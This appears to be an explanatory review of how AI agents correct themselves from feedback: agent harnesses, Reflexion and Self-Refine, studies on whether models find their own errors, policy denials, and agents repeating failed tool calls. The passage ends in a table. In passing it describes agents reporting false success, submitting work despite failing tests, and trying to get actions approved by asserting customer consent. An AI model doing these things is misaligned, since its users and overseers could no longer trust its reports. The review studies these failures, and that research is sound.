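# How AI agents fail when they correct themselves from feedback: repeated blocked actions, ungrounded explanations and missing oracles

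## How an agent corrects itself from feedback

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps and reads the results. The model itself only produces text, so developers wrap it in a second program, the harness, to let it search a database, edit a file or send an email. The harness runs the tool calls that the model writes and controls what text the model receives next. It also keeps the transcript, the record of earlier actions and results that the model reads before its next action.

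Failures also reach the model through the transcript. When a tool cannot carry out a call, it usually returns a line or two of explanation, which the model can use when it writes its next call. This is the simplest case of verbal self-correction, which means changing the next attempt in response to written feedback or criticism, without retraining the model. Developers can therefore add it to an existing model, but it depends on the feedback being right and the model acting on it.

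### One task through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting with a colleague, Dana, on 3 November at ten. The harness gives the model this request and a description of a calendar tool. The model writes a tool call with the date as "3 November". The harness passes the call to the calendar program, which cannot parse the date and returns the error "Invalid date. Use YYYY-MM-DD." The harness adds the call and the error to the transcript and queries the model again. The model writes the call with "2026-11-03", and the calendar program creates the entry and returns a confirmation. The harness adds this call and the confirmation to the transcript and queries the model once more. The model writes a message telling the user that the meeting is in the calendar, with no tool call, and the loop ends.

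Commercial agents follow the same cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each time the harness queries the model, the model produces either a tool call or a final message. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A final message ends the turn and returns control to the user, and nothing in this cycle requires a check that the work is done.

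Codex sends the whole history with every query, so the model has access to a failed attempt only through the text describing it. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can process at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version, which may omit that text.

Sometimes the feedback never reaches the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the chapter on tools in a published specification for connecting models to outside programs, divides failures into two classes. Protocol errors are problems with the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, and a harness may or may not show them to the model. Tool execution errors include a date in the wrong format or a value out of range, and a harness should pass these on so that the model can correct the call. The accepted proposal behind this rule, Model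 Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, uses the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects dates in the past. If the software treats the rejection as a protocol error, the model doesn't receive the reason and can't correct the date. The proposal reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, typically filled in a date in 2024 and then sent the same request three times. This is an anecdote from a document written to support a change, and it includes no count of cases.

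The habit of mixing written reasoning into the loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. They describe the agent as choosing each action $a_t$ on the basis of a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

where each $o$ is an observation, the text that comes back from the environment. ReAct adds one more kind of action, a "thought". A thought changes nothing in the environment and produces no observation. It only becomes part of the context for the next step, so the model can write down a plan or note that a search came back empty.

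Yao and colleagues, whose paper popularised the agent loop, tested ReAct on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and labelled samples of the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools and for none when it used ReAct. But 47% of the ReAct failures were reasoning errors. These included a frequent pattern specific to ReAct, in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

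Researchers disagree about how much the written thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined the method on household tasks in a text game and attributed its performance to the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the task, not to interleaving thoughts with actions. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, disrupted the results.

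### Reflexion and Self-Refine

ReAct corrects course within a single attempt. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea across attempts, and its design is still the standard example of verbal self-correction. It has four parts. An actor, which is a language model and often a ReAct agent, attempts the task. An evaluator scores the attempt, sometimes only as pass or fail. A self-reflection model reads the attempt and the score, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently. A memory stores these accounts, usually the last one to three, and the actor reads them before it tries again. The cycle repeats until an attempt passes or the agent reaches the limit on attempts.

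In one of their transcripts, an agent in a text game has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, then walks to desk 2 and twice tries to use the lamp. Each time the game replies that nothing happens. After the trial fails, the self-reflection model writes that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and adds that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial the agent goes to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. It took the mug first again, against its own advice, so the useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, not the stated cause of the failure.

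In this game the environment signals only when a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues needed another trigger for reflection. One was a harness rule that made the agent reflect if it had taken the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had used more than 30 actions. With this rule the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks. But on a simulated shopping site, where writing a good search query takes some creativity, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four trials, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the runs.

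The best-known Reflexion result comes from HumanEval, a benchmark in which the model writes short Python functions from a description. Reflexion solved 91.0% of the problems, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 writing one answer without the loop. Both figures are dated because GPT-4 is a 2023 model, but the source of the feedback still matters. The feedback came from tests the model wrote itself, which can pass an incorrect program, rather than from the benchmark's hidden tests. The harness discarded tests with invalid syntax and ran at most six of the rest, and the self-reflection model worked from the failures.

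A smaller experiment measured the effects of tests and written reflection separately. On 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and full Reflexion solved 68%. With tests but no reflection, the score stayed at 60%. With reflection but no tests, it fell to 52%. Shinn and colleagues suggest that the agent could not tell when its program was already correct and went on to damage it. Each eight-point difference represents only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

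Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, built a simpler loop in which one model does everything. It writes a first answer $y_0$ to an input $x$, writes feedback $fb_0$ on that answer, and then revises. Each revision takes in the whole history:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $p_{\text{refine}}$ is the instruction to revise, with examples, and $\|$ joins texts end to end. In the experiments the loop ran for at most four rounds. The model receives nothing from outside the loop and has only its own judgement of its answer. This is unaided self-correction, which the literature usually calls "intrinsic".

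The gains varied widely with the task. For GPT-4, Self-Refine raised the preference score for dialogue responses from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. In mathematics, the score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The dialogue figure needs some caution because GPT-4 judged its own responses, though Madaan and colleagues report a 71% correlation with human preferences on that task. They attribute the flat result in mathematics to the feedback step, where ChatGPT commented "everything looks good" on its own solution in 94% of cases. When an external source indicated whether the answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

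*Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* appeared in the same year and are similar. The main difference, according to the survey *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), is that *Reflexion* separates the feedback signal, such as a compiler's error message, from the written reflection on that signal. This separation lets the agent use hard evidence to correct itself, but it makes the method less general because someone has to design a suitable signal for each kind of task.

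Recent harnesses still use both methods. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) had a model write programs to solve grid puzzles, each of which comes with a few worked examples. The harness ran every candidate program on those examples and returned the expected and actual outputs. Although this feedback was very precise, turning off the revisions based on it lowered the score of 57.5 by only 0.75 points. Letting the agent drop a failing idea and look for a new pattern added 9.75 points, which suggests that precise feedback helps little when an agent keeps adjusting the wrong idea.

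### Where feedback comes from

All feedback reaches the model as text in the transcript, but how far the agent should rely on it depends largely on its source. In Self-Refine, the source is the model's own opinion. Feedback can also come from another model. The 2024 survey cites Self-Correct, which trains a separate corrector model to write the criticism, and Shinn and colleagues tried a second instance of a language model as their evaluator. Feedback can also be the result of running a tool or test, such as the calendar program's error message about the date, a compiler's message or a failed unit test.

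A policy check is a program that compares each proposed tool call with written rules and allows or denies it. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) places one between the model and its tools. The check takes its facts from the live database and a log of earlier events, so an agent cannot get a refund approved by writing that the customer has already agreed. When it denies a call, it can return the rule the call broke and a plain-language hint, such as a suggestion to ask the customer to confirm.

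People supply feedback too. In Bolin's example, the agent reports that it has added an architecture diagram, and the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. A person can also refuse an action before the agent takes it, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that someone always be able to.

Some of these sources are oracles, meaning that they reliably show whether a result is correct, independently of the agent's own opinion. In the HotpotQA experiments with Reflexion, the environment was an oracle for that benchmark because it compared each answer with the answer on file and reported to the agent whether they matched. A stand-in check is an imperfect test used where no oracle exists, such as a model acting as judge or the tests that Reflexion's model wrote for itself on HumanEval. The self-written tests are easy to mistake for an oracle because a real interpreter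 runs them and reports a pass or a failure. But the model decided what to test and what the right output would be, so the results only show whether the code meets the model's own expectations.

An oracle for one question may also have no information about the next. The calendar program reliably shows whether an entry exists, but not whether the user meant a different Dana.

### Errors and denials

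An agent receives an error when an action was tried and failed, and a denial when an action was not carried out because a rule forbids it or a condition is unmet. The two call for different next steps.

The rejected date is an error. The agent is allowed to make this booking, but the call was malformed, so it should correct the call and send it again. Now suppose the date is fine, but the meeting is in the boardroom and a policy check blocks the booking because the office manager has not approved it. Rewording the date, title or guest list won't help. The agent has to ask the manager, and once the approval is on record, the same call will go through. If company rules reserve the boardroom for directors, the agent should stop trying and tell the user.

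Sankar and colleagues distinguish between whether a call is well-formed and whether it is permitted. Permission can depend on the state of the database, on earlier actions or on what the customer has approved. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, and sorted all 1,613 denials by what it would have taken to resolve them.

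| What the situation required | Denials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A tool from the agent's own set | 534 | 33% |
| An earlier step, such as verifying the customer's identity | 298 | 18% |
| Different values in the same call | 252 | 16% |
| No call, because the action was already done | 191 | 12% |
| The customer's approval | 185 | 11% |
| No call, because the rules do not allow the action | 153 | 9% |

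Editing the call, which is the natural response to an error, could have helped in about one case in six. In more than one case in five, the agent should have made no call at all. In most of the largest group of cases, telecoms agents were trying to operate functions on the customer's own phone. The two smallest models issued about 72% of all blocked calls, so stronger models might produce a different mix of cases.

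An agent has to read the error message to tell the two situations apart, and the message format may not distinguish them. The Model Context Protocol uses the same error flag for a malformed date and a breach of a business rule, so the agent can tell only from the wording that the first needs a new date and the second needs a manager's signature.

The loop can break down in three ways. An agent may repeat an action that has just failed or that a rule has blocked, even when its transcript reports the failure. It may produce an ungrounded explanation, which is a reason or diagnosis that its observations don't support, and base its next attempt on that. Or it may have no oracle, as is common in security work, which makes it hard to tell a finished task from a false success, where the agent reports that a task is done when it is not.

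## Whether a model can find its own mistakes

An agent with no test result, error message or user comment to go on can still reread its answer and revise it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that on reasoning tasks this tends to make the answers worse. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A model can correct an answer only if it detects that the answer is wrong.
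2. A model is unreliable at detecting errors in its own work.
3. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones will spoil some of the right ones when it revises.

If all three hold, a model needs an external signal to correct its reasoning reliably. Even then, revision won't necessarily lower the score, because a model may also repair some wrong answers by chance. Whether the score falls depends partly on how many answers were right before revision.

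### The condition for a gain

Suppose a model answers a share $A$ of questions correctly, and that revising spoils a share $b$ of its right answers and repairs a share $c$ of its wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-b) + (1-A)c.$$

Subtracting $A$ leaves a change of $(1-A)c - Ab$, which is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{A}{1-A}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of right answers for each wrong one, so it rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that $c$ must be more than 3 times $b$ at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times $b$ at 95%. At 95.5%, where GPT-4 started in one of the 2023 tests, the factor is about 21. At 95% accuracy, a model that changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones becomes less accurate even if it corrects every wrong answer.

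The same revising habits can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. With $b$ at 5% and $c$ at 30%, a model that starts at 70% rises to 75.5%, while a model that starts at 95% falls to about 92%. More rounds won't rescue the stronger model. If $b$ and $c$ stay constant, accuracy drifts towards $c/(b+c)$, here about 86%, from whichever side it starts. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) describes this path with the formula

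$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t(Upp - Acc_0),$$

where $Acc_0$ is the first score, $Acc_t$ is the score after $t$ rounds and $Upp$ is the level it converges to. With constant rates, $\alpha$ equals $1-b-c$.

Detection affects both the repair rate and the spoiling rate. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the repair rate into the share of wrong claims that a detector flags and the share of those that the model then gets right. The spoiling rate splits the same way, into the share of correct claims that the detector flags and the share of those that the model then gets wrong. Good detection is therefore not enough by itself. If a model never learned an obscure chemical fact, flagging its answer barely raises accuracy, because the next attempt is likely to be wrong too.

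### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues chose tests on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. GSM8K contains grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again given that feedback, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on 1,319 GSM8K questions and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, and GPT-4 on a random 200 from each set.

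In one version, the experimenters checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop once the answer was right. In the other, the model corrected itself unaided and decided whether to keep its answer. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
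| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

CommonSenseQA's multiple-choice format probably contributed a lot to GPT-3.5's collapse on the test. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to review the answer may push the model towards another option. The wording of the prompt also mattered. On GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo dropped from 91.5% to 88.0% when told to report serious problems, but only to 91.0% when told to verify the answer and explain. None of the three prompts Huang and colleagues tried on that model raised its score.

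The answer key explains the earlier gains. The key, rather than the model, identifies the wrong answers, so the loop never changes a right one. This sets $b$ to zero, and the score cannot fall. A program that replaced each rejected answer with a random guess would also improve under this rule. Huang and colleagues found that *Reflexion*'s gains on HotpotQA also disappeared without the answer key.

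Totals like these also don't show how many answers changed. Without help, GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 191 right answers to 183, and only 9 answers were wrong at the start. Reitich shows that these numbers fit anything from no wrong answers fixed and 8 right ones spoiled to 9 fixed and 17 spoiled. With the answer key, the changes can be counted exactly. The score rose from 191 to 195, so the model fixed 4 answers and spoiled none.

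Huang and colleagues found two other ways researchers can mistake something else for self-correction. They can ignore how many responses a method uses. Copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses per question, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Researchers can also start from a poor prompt. On a constrained writing task from *Self-Refine*, the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues moved that information into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

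### Finding an error and fixing it

A model's score can fall after self-correction because it missed its mistakes or because it found them and corrected them badly. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle and marked the first mistake in each. In one solution, the model sorts four words alphabetically and leaves out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Such mistakes are easy to see, and human annotators with no special expertise almost always agreed on where they were.

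The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five, named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in 52.9% of cases. When prompted to judge each step in turn, the models became better at locating real mistakes but more often reported mistakes in solutions that had none.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model rewrote that step, with some randomness so that the new version would differ, and continued from there. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, this corrected 44% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7% of the right ones. When the researchers picked the step at random, it corrected 20% and still spoiled 7%. Most of the puzzle sets included only 45 solutions with right answers, so 7% is three answers.

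These results support the premise that models are unreliable at detecting their own errors, at least for models of that period. They also count against the premise that correction requires detection, because rewriting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, without first finding the error. Detection helps by directing the rewriting to wrong answers and protecting the right ones.

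Correction can lower accuracy even when every mistake is located perfectly. Using the rates for shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. Correction can spoil a right answer because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. They also trained a small model to locate mistakes, and it did better than a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five puzzle types. Its accuracy was between 6% and 38%, well below the 60–70% at which rewriting began to help in their simulations.

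### Measurements from 2026

Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested unaided revision on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and several other models. When the results were pooled across models, revision improved the score on every benchmark.

The largest gains came on satisfiability puzzles, where the model has to assign true or false to each variable to make a logical formula true. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, because the model only has to substitute the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without turning any right answers wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rose from 97% to 100%. No model turned right answers wrong on more than 2.1% of the puzzles.

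The same Claude model behaved very differently on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It answered 11% correctly at first. Revision raised the score to 13.5% by fixing wrong answers worth 11 points and spoiling right answers worth 8.5. Since the model abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers, it was probably guessing again rather than finding errors. Gemini 3 Pro Preview spoiled far fewer right answers on the open-ended questions of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. It started at 80.9%, gained 1.8 points from repairs and lost 0.4.

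Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily the answers to each BBEH task could be checked, and these ratings correlated with the gain from revision (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This weakens the premise that models are bad at detecting their own errors, since they seem to do it fairly well when checking is easier than solving. The result is of little help with open-ended questions, such as whether a program has a security flaw. The study also did not compare revision with a majority vote over several answers, the control that had undercut the debate result in 2023.

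*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) is a larger study with less encouraging results. It covered 29 models that anyone can download, including reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length before answering. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. For some models, Zhang reports how many answers changed in each direction, so we can compare the gain condition with the outcome.

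| Model and test | First accuracy | $c/b$ needed | $c/b$ observed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 3.9 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 6.1 | 14.5 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 12.3 | 10.7 | −0.3 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, spoiled only 2.5% of its right answers, but its accuracy still fell because it had so few wrong answers to fix. The test cut off about half of its working at a length limit, so it may do better with more room. The largest gain in the table, 25.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B, is also suspect. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, measured the same model at 84.4% on the same test without any revision, so much of the gain may come from a setup that produced poor first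 answers. Huang and colleagues had found the same fault in *Self-Refine*.

Better models may also make errors that are harder for them to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that GPT-3.5 repaired 68% of its errors over three rounds, while a stronger DeepSeek model repaired 20% in the first round and made no further progress. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from setting up the problem incorrectly. A comparison of three models can't establish a general trend, and Gemini's perfect result on the satisfiability puzzles doesn't fit this one. If the pattern holds, the gain condition becomes harder to meet as models improve, because $A$ rises and $c$ falls.

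One approach is to revise only the answers that are likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On the causal test, another classifier blocked every useful change, so accuracy stayed at 56.1%, whereas revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, and the classifiers were trained on answers whose correctness was already known.

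### Training a model to check itself

If detection is the weak point, developers can train models to get better at it. Ma and colleagues taught three small models a fixed routine: attempt a maths problem, then write a check that ends in a verdict. The model tries again if the verdict is "incorrect" and stops if it is "correct". It gets no outside feedback during this routine.

The training had two stages. The model first learned from several thousand example solutions that contained its own wrong attempts, followed by checks that caught them and a final right answer. Ma and colleagues trained it to reproduce the checks and the final solution but not the wrong attempts, so that it wouldn't learn to make the mistakes. The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the simplest version, a solution earned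 a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the answer key and −1 if it didn't.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B caught more of its mistakes when it checked its work without solving the problem again, but it also rejected more right answers. This kind of check caught 68% of wrong answers and approved 83% of right ones, compared with 57% and 91% when the model re-solved the problem. Ma and colleagues suspect that a model's earlier solution sways it when it re-solves a problem, and they trained on the kind of check that avoids re-solving. Reinforcement learning then increased the share of wrong answers that the model corrected and reduced the share of right answers that it changed to wrong ones.

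On MATH500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, the first stage raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Self-checking contributed less than this gain suggests, because the starting model was a base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The developer's own instruction-trained version scored 83.2%, and training on the same amount of long worked reasoning from another model gave 80.2%. The other two models improved less. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 48.0% to 55.0%.

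Still, the change in repaired and spoiled answers is evidence against treating language models' unreliability at detecting their own errors as permanent. The outside signal now comes during training, where an answer key decides every reward, instead of during use. This works for mathematics because developers have plenty of problems with known answers. The skill partly carried over to tests of logic and general reasoning, although the training included no examples from them. The trained model scored 90.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of inference, compared with 81.2% for the developer's version, but the two tied at 61.6% on a test of formal logic.

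### Whose claim it is

A model may fail to flag some errors for reasons that have little to do with its ability to find them. Harnesses label every piece of text in the transcript with a role, which marks its source as the user, a tool, the system or the model itself. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that label affects how a model treats a false statement.

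The researchers took a model's correct working on a problem and inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, as one of the model's own thoughts. They let the model continue for two turns, kept the problems on which it failed to correct the claim, and then asked it to audit its reasoning. In the baseline, the claim appeared only among the model's thoughts. In the other conditions, an identical copy also appeared as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in a memory supplied by the system. Another language model judged whether the reply explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

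The experiment covered nine models and 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems per combination. The table shows the share of arithmetic problems on which each of five models flagged the claim.

| Model | Own thought | User message | Calculator result | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
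| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning model) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

At least one new label produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Repeating the claim could itself have drawn attention to it, so Chen and colleagues ran a control on Qwen2.5-72B that placed the second copy among the model's thoughts too. The control raised flagging by 7 points, compared with 53 for the memory entry. Putting the copy in brackets or behind a neutral tag added 17 to 23 points, so part of the effect comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Warning the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors made it flag the claim less often.

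This weakens the premise about detection, because the models could recognise the false claim: they rejected the same words when they seemed to come from someone else. Chen and colleagues suggest that training gives models much more practice at answering other people's statements than at challenging their own. This is a conjecture, and their one attempt to read the difference from Qwen's internal representations failed to predict which claims the model would reject.

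But flagging the claim did not make the final answers significantly more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B ended with the right answer on 77% of problems in the baseline and 80% with the memory entry. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 70% to 57%, but with only 30 problems that drop is not statistically significant. In the baseline, both models had mostly reached the right answer by redoing the calculation without ever rejecting the false claim, so here too a model could correct an answer without explicitly detecting the error. The false claim then remains unchallenged in the transcript, where another agent may later rely on it.

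The gap was generally smaller in reasoning models, but it varied. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the false claim in all 57 trials, however it was labeled. Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning mode on, flagged it in 53% of baseline trials and 83% of trials with the memory entry. Training may already have closed much of the gap in some models.

The design also leaves out locating the error, which Tyen and colleagues found to be the hardest step. The experimenters knew which claim was false and pointed to it by copying it, whereas a working agent would first have to find it. They had also planted the claim, and a model may reject a planted arithmetic slip more readily than an error that follows from its own misunderstanding.

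Every relabelled claim in the main experiment was false, so Chen and colleagues did not measure how often a model would reject a true one. A harness that relabelled doubtful steps would inevitably relabel some correct ones, and the model might replace some of those with mistakes. The researchers expect this to be rare, because the models rarely accepted a false claim from an outside source. But a model that readily rejects outside claims could reject true ones as well.

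## Repeating an action that has just failed

Agents often repeat a tool call that has just failed, even though the error message shows that it failed. This may be partly because the transcript also contains the failed call, and language models tend to copy text from their context.

### What counts as a repeat

An agent makes an exact repeat when it calls the same tool with the same arguments after that call has failed. It makes a reworded repeat when it changes the text of the call without fixing the cause of the failure. If the calendar program rejects "3 November" because of its format, sending "3 November" again is an exact repeat and sending "Nov 3" is a reworded one.

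Sometimes an agent should repeat a failed call. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by what the agent should do next. If a web service is briefly unavailable, the agent should retry. If an edit fails because a required field was empty, the agent should fill in the field. If a service requires an access token that the agent doesn't have, the agent should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

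Agents also fail to retry when they should. Woo and colleagues found that after a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did. A harness that blocked every repeated call would also prevent these correct retries. But some calls are unsafe to repeat. A payment request that timed out may still have gone through, and sending it again could charge the customer twice.

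This makes repetition awkward to count. *EmailBench* (2026), a test of office agents, warns that several calls to one tool may simply be an agent paging through results or fetching several items. *LiveClawBench* (2026) scores recovery as

$$\frac{n_{\text{changed}} + n_{\text{switched}}}{n_{\text{errors}}},$$

where the top line counts the times an agent changed the failing call's arguments or switched to another tool after an error. On this measure a correct retry after a temporary fault lowers the score, and a pointless rewording raises it. The rule that Shinn and colleagues built into *Reflexion* avoids the first problem, because it treats an agent as stuck only if the same action keeps producing the same response.

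### How often agents repeat themselves

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when they are already in a loop. They ran agents on existing benchmarks, including software repair and web tasks, and saved transcripts up to points where the agent had repeated actions and had enough evidence to make a better choice. They gave each transcript to a range of models and asked only for the next step. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether that step took account of the history, ignored it or fell somewhere in between.

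The share of steps that clearly ignored the history ranged from 21% for DeepSeek-reasoner to 59% for Llama-3.1-70B. It was 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 35% for GPT-4o. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the share was 35% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 31% for the 72-billion-parameter model. The DeepSeek result is incomplete because some transcripts were too long for the model.

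These figures don't measure how often agents loop in ordinary use, because Zhang and colleagues chose moments when agents had already gone wrong. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human labels on 76% of 160 sampled cases. Those cases covered every kind of failure in the benchmark, including agents that submit work despite failing tests.

Newer models still repeat themselves. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini-3-Flash on two sets of questions that require looking up several facts. The model repeated a call with identical arguments in 30–45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time, but in only 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned the whole sequence of calls in advance. Other models showed the same pattern less strongly. The count includes any identical call, so some repeats may have been harmless, but many followed an error or an empty result.

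Two other benchmarks measured what agents do after an error. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), which uses scientific tools, models escaped from a loop in 35.7% of cases and successfully switched to another approach in 15.3%. The weaker models looped most. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), the agent kept calling tools intensively after the first error but never recovered in 48.6% of failed runs with unreliable tools. In another 26.7%, it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. The 48.6% includes agents that tried different calls, so it is not a repetition rate. All of these studies predate the strongest models of autumn 2026.

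### Corrective gain

Zhang and colleagues attribute repetition to poor memory of earlier steps or a wrong diagnosis of the problem. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tests a different explanation, that the record of the failure itself makes a repeat more likely.

Suppose an agent has to look up a colleague. The correct call is `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, but the agent writes `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the tool returns an error because `contact_name` isn't a valid argument. The harness adds both the call and the error to the transcript. If the error works as intended, the model should now be less likely to repeat the wrong call.

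Gumaan measures this with a quantity called corrective gain. Let $P_{\text{before}}$ be the probability that the model writes a particular faulty call when the transcript doesn't yet contain it. Let $P_{\text{error}}$ be the probability that it writes exactly the same call once the transcript contains the call and its error message. The gain is

$$G = \ln P_{\text{before}} - \ln P_{\text{error}}.$$

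If $G$ is positive, recording the failure makes a repeat less likely. If $G$ is negative, it makes a repeat more likely.

In this experiment, the models only assign probabilities to strings that Gumaan prepared in advance and do not act themselves, so every model faces the same mistakes. The main test uses a simulated office with twelve tools. Gumaan broke correct tool calls in eight ways, such as leaving out an argument or misspelling the tool's name. A second test introduces a small fault into a working Python function and uses the error message from the real interpreter.

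The gain was negative for all six models tested, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. In the office test it averaged −17.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about −1.03 nats for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the call. A change of 1.03 nats changes a token's probability by a factor of about 2.8. Gumaan describes this as a factor of 2.8 in the odds, but a difference between log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. Program repair, which Gumaan tested on three of the models, also gave about −1 nat per token.

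Because a string can become far more probable and still be very unlikely, Gumaan compared the failed call with three alternatives, one correct and two wrong. On average, the failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token, the models would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure.

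| Model | Gain per token (nats) | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
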